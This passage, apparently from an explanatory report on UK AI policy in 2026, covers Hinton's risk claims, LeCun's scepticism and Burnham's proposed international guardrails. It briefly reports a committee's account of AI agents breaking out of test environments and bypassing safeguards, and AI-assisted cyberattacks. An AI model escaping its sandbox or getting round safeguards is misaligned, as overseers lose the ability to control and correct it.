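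The letter supports a more cautious version of Hinton's last step. The directors wrote that existing methods have limits and may fail on stronger systems, not that nobody can make any AI safe. The published passages don't mention machines that copy themselves or persuade people to give up power. Earlier that month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had cited incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. These incidents are better evidence for Hinton's claim that AI can get round safeguards than the laboratory tests available to him in January 2025.

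Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reported that LeCun was still telling people in May 2026 to ignore alarming forecasts from AI bosses, at least about jobs, because the bosses have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. The institute sells no models, so that complaint does not apply to it, but a body that exists to test dangerous AI has its own reasons to take the danger seriously.

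Burnham called for international agreement on four guardrails. Governments could start now on three of them: openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of criminals. The other is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Governments can agree to require this, but somebody still has to work out how to do it. Burnham hopes to get a "Manchester Compact" through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, but he accepted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November. CEO Interviews reports that Hinton is somewhat more optimistic than he was a year or two earlier about designing AI that will "care about us".

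Burnham told the MPs it was not "all doom". He also said that AI appeared to have helped with a cyberattack that forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.
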